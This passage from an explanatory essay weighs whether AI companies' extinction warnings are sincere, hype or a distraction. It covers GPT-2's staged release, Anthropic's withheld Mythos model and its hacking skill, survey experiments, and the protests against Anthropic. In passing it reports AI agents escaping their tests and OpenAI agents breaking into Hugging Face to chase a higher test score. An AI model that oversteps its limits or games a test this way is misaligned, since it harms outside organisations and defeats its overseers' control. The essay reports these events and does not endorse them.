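There are exceptions. Microsoft's chief technology officer signed the extinction statement, and so did Hassabis, whose laboratory belongs to Google. The warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic also grew softer in 2024. This counts against the argument that the two companies, unlike Microsoft and Meta, which already had customers, used warnings to convince investors that they would own the future. If they had, the warnings should have grown louder when they needed money. Altman had already said in November 2023, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct," and his September 2024 essay on the coming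 age of intelligence named only changes in the job market as a drawback. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion the next month. Amodei's long essay of that October was mostly about how well AI could turn out.

The timing in 2026 supports the critics more, since the warnings grew louder in the same months as a share offering. But that year AI agents also escaped from their tests and AI began to do much of the companies' research, and either development would have given a sincere person reason to speak up.

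Paid advertising also provides some evidence against the charge of hype. Serazio, a professor of communication, studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency. In the ones he describes, AI organises a book club, writes a child's fan letter and helps with a eulogy. If companies believed that danger sold their product to ordinary people, some of their commercials would presumably mention it. But these commercials are aimed at consumers, and the hype charge is more plausible when the audience is investors.

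### Sincere people with something to sell

Alexander considers the hype, distraction and capture stories "clearly false". He cites the concern among independent researchers, the debate that Amodei joined in 2013, before he worked in the industry, and what Amodei did as an employee of OpenAI. In a 2017 interview, Amodei worried that safety would suffer as more organisations joined the race, and hoped they could be made to cooperate. He hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body resembling NATO. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman kept going back to how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

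So Amodei's 2026 plan for companies to agree on a pace develops an idea he had nine years earlier, when OpenAI had no chatbot to advertise. It is hard to explain that as a sales technique. (Brockman has since put his name to proposed limits of his own.)

Finally, Alexander argues that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". The lawsuits that quote the companies' warnings suggest he has a point. But the analysts Peck interviewed saw no harm to the share price, and Singh thought attention was exactly what a company wanted before selling shares. The strategy could therefore help a share offering even if it hurt the company later.

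His case has two larger weaknesses. First, a warning can be both sincere and profitable. Serazio grants that the risks may be real but calls the warnings part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". Richard Seymour, who wrote the Jacobin article, doesn't doubt that Coxon and Evan Hubinger mean what they say.

People who believed early in very powerful AI were unusually likely to start companies to build it. Their fear and their commercial optimism came from the same forecast, so a founder who overestimated AI would have exaggerated both its danger and its commercial prospects. Some also used the fear to launch their projects. OpenAI's founders presented it in 2015 as a safer alternative to leaving the technology to Google, ten months after Altman published his warning about superhuman machines. OpenAI had no product to sell yet, but the danger could attract donors and researchers. Amodei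 had no such project in 2013, which makes his early warnings better evidence of sincere concern than Altman's.

If intentions don't matter, supporters of the hype charge need to show that warnings raised sales or investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* suggests a simpler explanation: ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the faster development then made people worry. Anthropic's shares closed 17 percent above the offer price on their first day, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026), but Singh told Peck that investors were focusing on how fast revenue had grown. Nobody has separated the effect of the warnings from the effect of that growth.

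Seymour also objects to the content of the warnings. He argues that a language model has no more goals than a thermostat, and that people who issue the warnings first use "goal" to describe what a system regularly does, then treat it as something that makes the system act. He may be right about the philosophy, but when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face seeking a higher test score, Hugging Face's security staff had the same work to do whether or not the agents had a goal in Seymour's sense.

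### GPT-2

Warnings about particular models are easier to check than forecasts of extinction. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote fairly convincing English paragraphs. It said it would withhold the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), because people might use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released a version with 124 million parameters instead.

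Howard's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) reported that academic researchers mostly objected to OpenAI withholding the model. They said it was nothing special and that OpenAI could only be withholding it to attract the media. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that the decision had "catapulted" OpenAI into the public eye, and that researchers were divided over whether it was a smart precaution or a stunt. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, though there is no evidence that the warning played a part.

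OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages. In August it said it planned to publish the full model within a few months unless its partners' research or misuse of the current version gave it a reason not to. It did so in November, after others had already released larger models. People gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, hardly more than the 6.72 they gave the next smaller version. Outside researchers had shown that misuse was possible by training GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. But OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", while admitting that it could not know about every threat.

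The warning was therefore wrong, or at least early, about GPT-2, but it was more accurate about later models. In May 2024 OpenAI said it had shut down five covert influence operations that used its much stronger models, although none seemed to have gained a much larger audience by using them.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Amodei co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, and Jack Clark was OpenAI's policy director. Seven years later their own company, Anthropic, withheld a model. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, Anthropic said in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before others had a comparable tool.

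Sceptics quickly made the same complaint as in 2019. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted one who said it "smells overhyped" and pointed out that outsiders couldn't test the model. Marcus himself stressed that AI can do harm without matching human intelligence. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin put himself at "50/50" on the question, after critics called his own explainer too alarmist.

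This time some outsiders could test the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, called Mythos a "step up" over earlier models and found a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. Mythos scored 57.2 on one hacking test, compared with 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Anthropic's best public model at the time, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026). Tom Quinn reported on the news site Digit that the institute could not tell whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system.

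*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho et al., 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, compiles the public evidence. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, it concludes that the jump in writing working attacks was real and large, about seven months ahead of the trend. It reaches no firm conclusion about the jump in finding flaws, because Glasswing's participants had also spent much more money looking for them.

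The number of repairs has been disappointing. Patrick Garrity, who has followed the programme since April, reports in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that by 2 November Anthropic had counted 37,966 findings, made 7,349 of them public and marked 217 as fixed. Since early September, the list had grown by nearly 12,000 and the number of fixes by 15. According to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Anthropic says it doesn't have enough people to check the findings and has begun sending unverified reports to maintainers who ask for them. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, reviewed 34 such reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones.

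Garrity works for a company that sells information about software flaws, and his evidence is mixed. He found 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities that he could credit to Anthropic, twice as many as Anthropic lists as fixed. Attackers had exploited only two of them, though any that remain unrepaired are still dangerous. He takes the low number as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but Anthropic had kept the model from most attackers and told maintainers about flaws before telling the public, so successful precautions could also explain it.

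Anthropic's claim about the model's skill has held up, but its claim to have found thousands of serious flaws is only partly confirmed. The broader fear that AI could break into real companies came true in July, though the agents that did it belonged to OpenAI. By then Anthropic had released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, two months after announcing Mythos. That gave defenders little time, and the repair figures suggest they made little progress.

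Neither warning was about extinction, so neither is much of a test of the companies' forecasts about far stronger systems.

### Testing the distraction charge

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, describes how the subject had by then reached the White House and Downing Street. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a committee of the British House of Lords later said apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems such as cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation.

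Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of extinction distracts ordinary people from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. For consistency, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were, and how serious they would be.

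The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Change in ratings of immediate harms after extinction headlines | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
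| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18, significant | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Seriousness if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

Significance here is adjusted for the many hypotheses the researchers tested, since a few would otherwise appear significant by chance. Only the drop in seriousness supports the distraction charge, and it disappeared in the larger experiment that followed. People in every group also thought immediate harms were more likely than extinction. These results are good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or lost jobs, at least after one set of headlines.

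The experimental evidence is much less informative about governments. A participant can rate two dangers as very serious, but an official who spends time on one can't spend that time on the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can obscure well-documented harms.

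The best test would be to compare how much attention parliaments and newspapers gave to extinction and to present harms before and after May 2023. Roe and Perkins found much alarm in British headlines about AI from early 2023, but that doesn't show that the alarm displaced other subjects. In December 2023 Erich Grunewald, a researcher in AI policy, looked at new policies, internet searches and the funding of groups that work on present harms. He found some reason to think that attention to extinction had not reduced attention to those harms, though he called none of his evidence conclusive.

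Officials' behaviour since then gives mixed evidence on whether warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms. More than 100 organisations, including Britain's main trade union federation, complained that the Bletchley summit had sidelined the workers and communities most affected by AI. This mattered because Rishi Sunak could hold only a limited number of summits. In the United States, however, Congress has passed no law to prevent AI catastrophe but did pass the Take It Down Act in 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. The Trump administration turned away from talk of catastrophe that year but didn't turn back to present harms, because it cared about neither. In its action plan, it directed the government's standards agency to remove misinformation and diversity from its guidance on AI risk.

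The companies' conduct doesn't look much like an attempt to distract people either. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* points out that OpenAI's agreements with departing staff restricted criticism of every kind. A company that wanted people to talk about extinction instead of other harms would have had no reason to silence employees who worried about extinction.

### Whether the warnings have backfired

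Surveys by the Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in late 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023, then stayed at about half for the next two years. The extinction statement could explain the rise, but the arrival of ChatGPT could explain it equally well. The surveys also measured opinion of AI, not of the companies. By autumn 2026 most Americans thought AI companies had done too little to prevent serious harm, but they could have reached that view because of the Hugging Face attack or fear for their jobs, without having heard Amodei's warnings.

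The damage is easier to see among politicians and former allies. In October Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" and called his comments "panic-inducing" (Stan 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’*). Paul Kedrosky, an investor, told Peck that some of his colleagues feared the talk of doom would lead the White House to take a stake in Anthropic and dilute everyone else's.

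On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, which had collected Amodei's signature in 2023, joined a protest called the MisAnthropic Statement. Its signatories complain that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first", as quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) reports that they included Nobel and Turing Award winners and a well-known campaigner for faster AI development who goes by Beff Jezos. The next day, more than 100 people, including Coxon, demonstrated outside Anthropic's headquarters. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, says in Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed.

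These critics are angry with Amodei because they believe his warnings. Investors who ignored the warnings were not angry with him, and they bought the shares.
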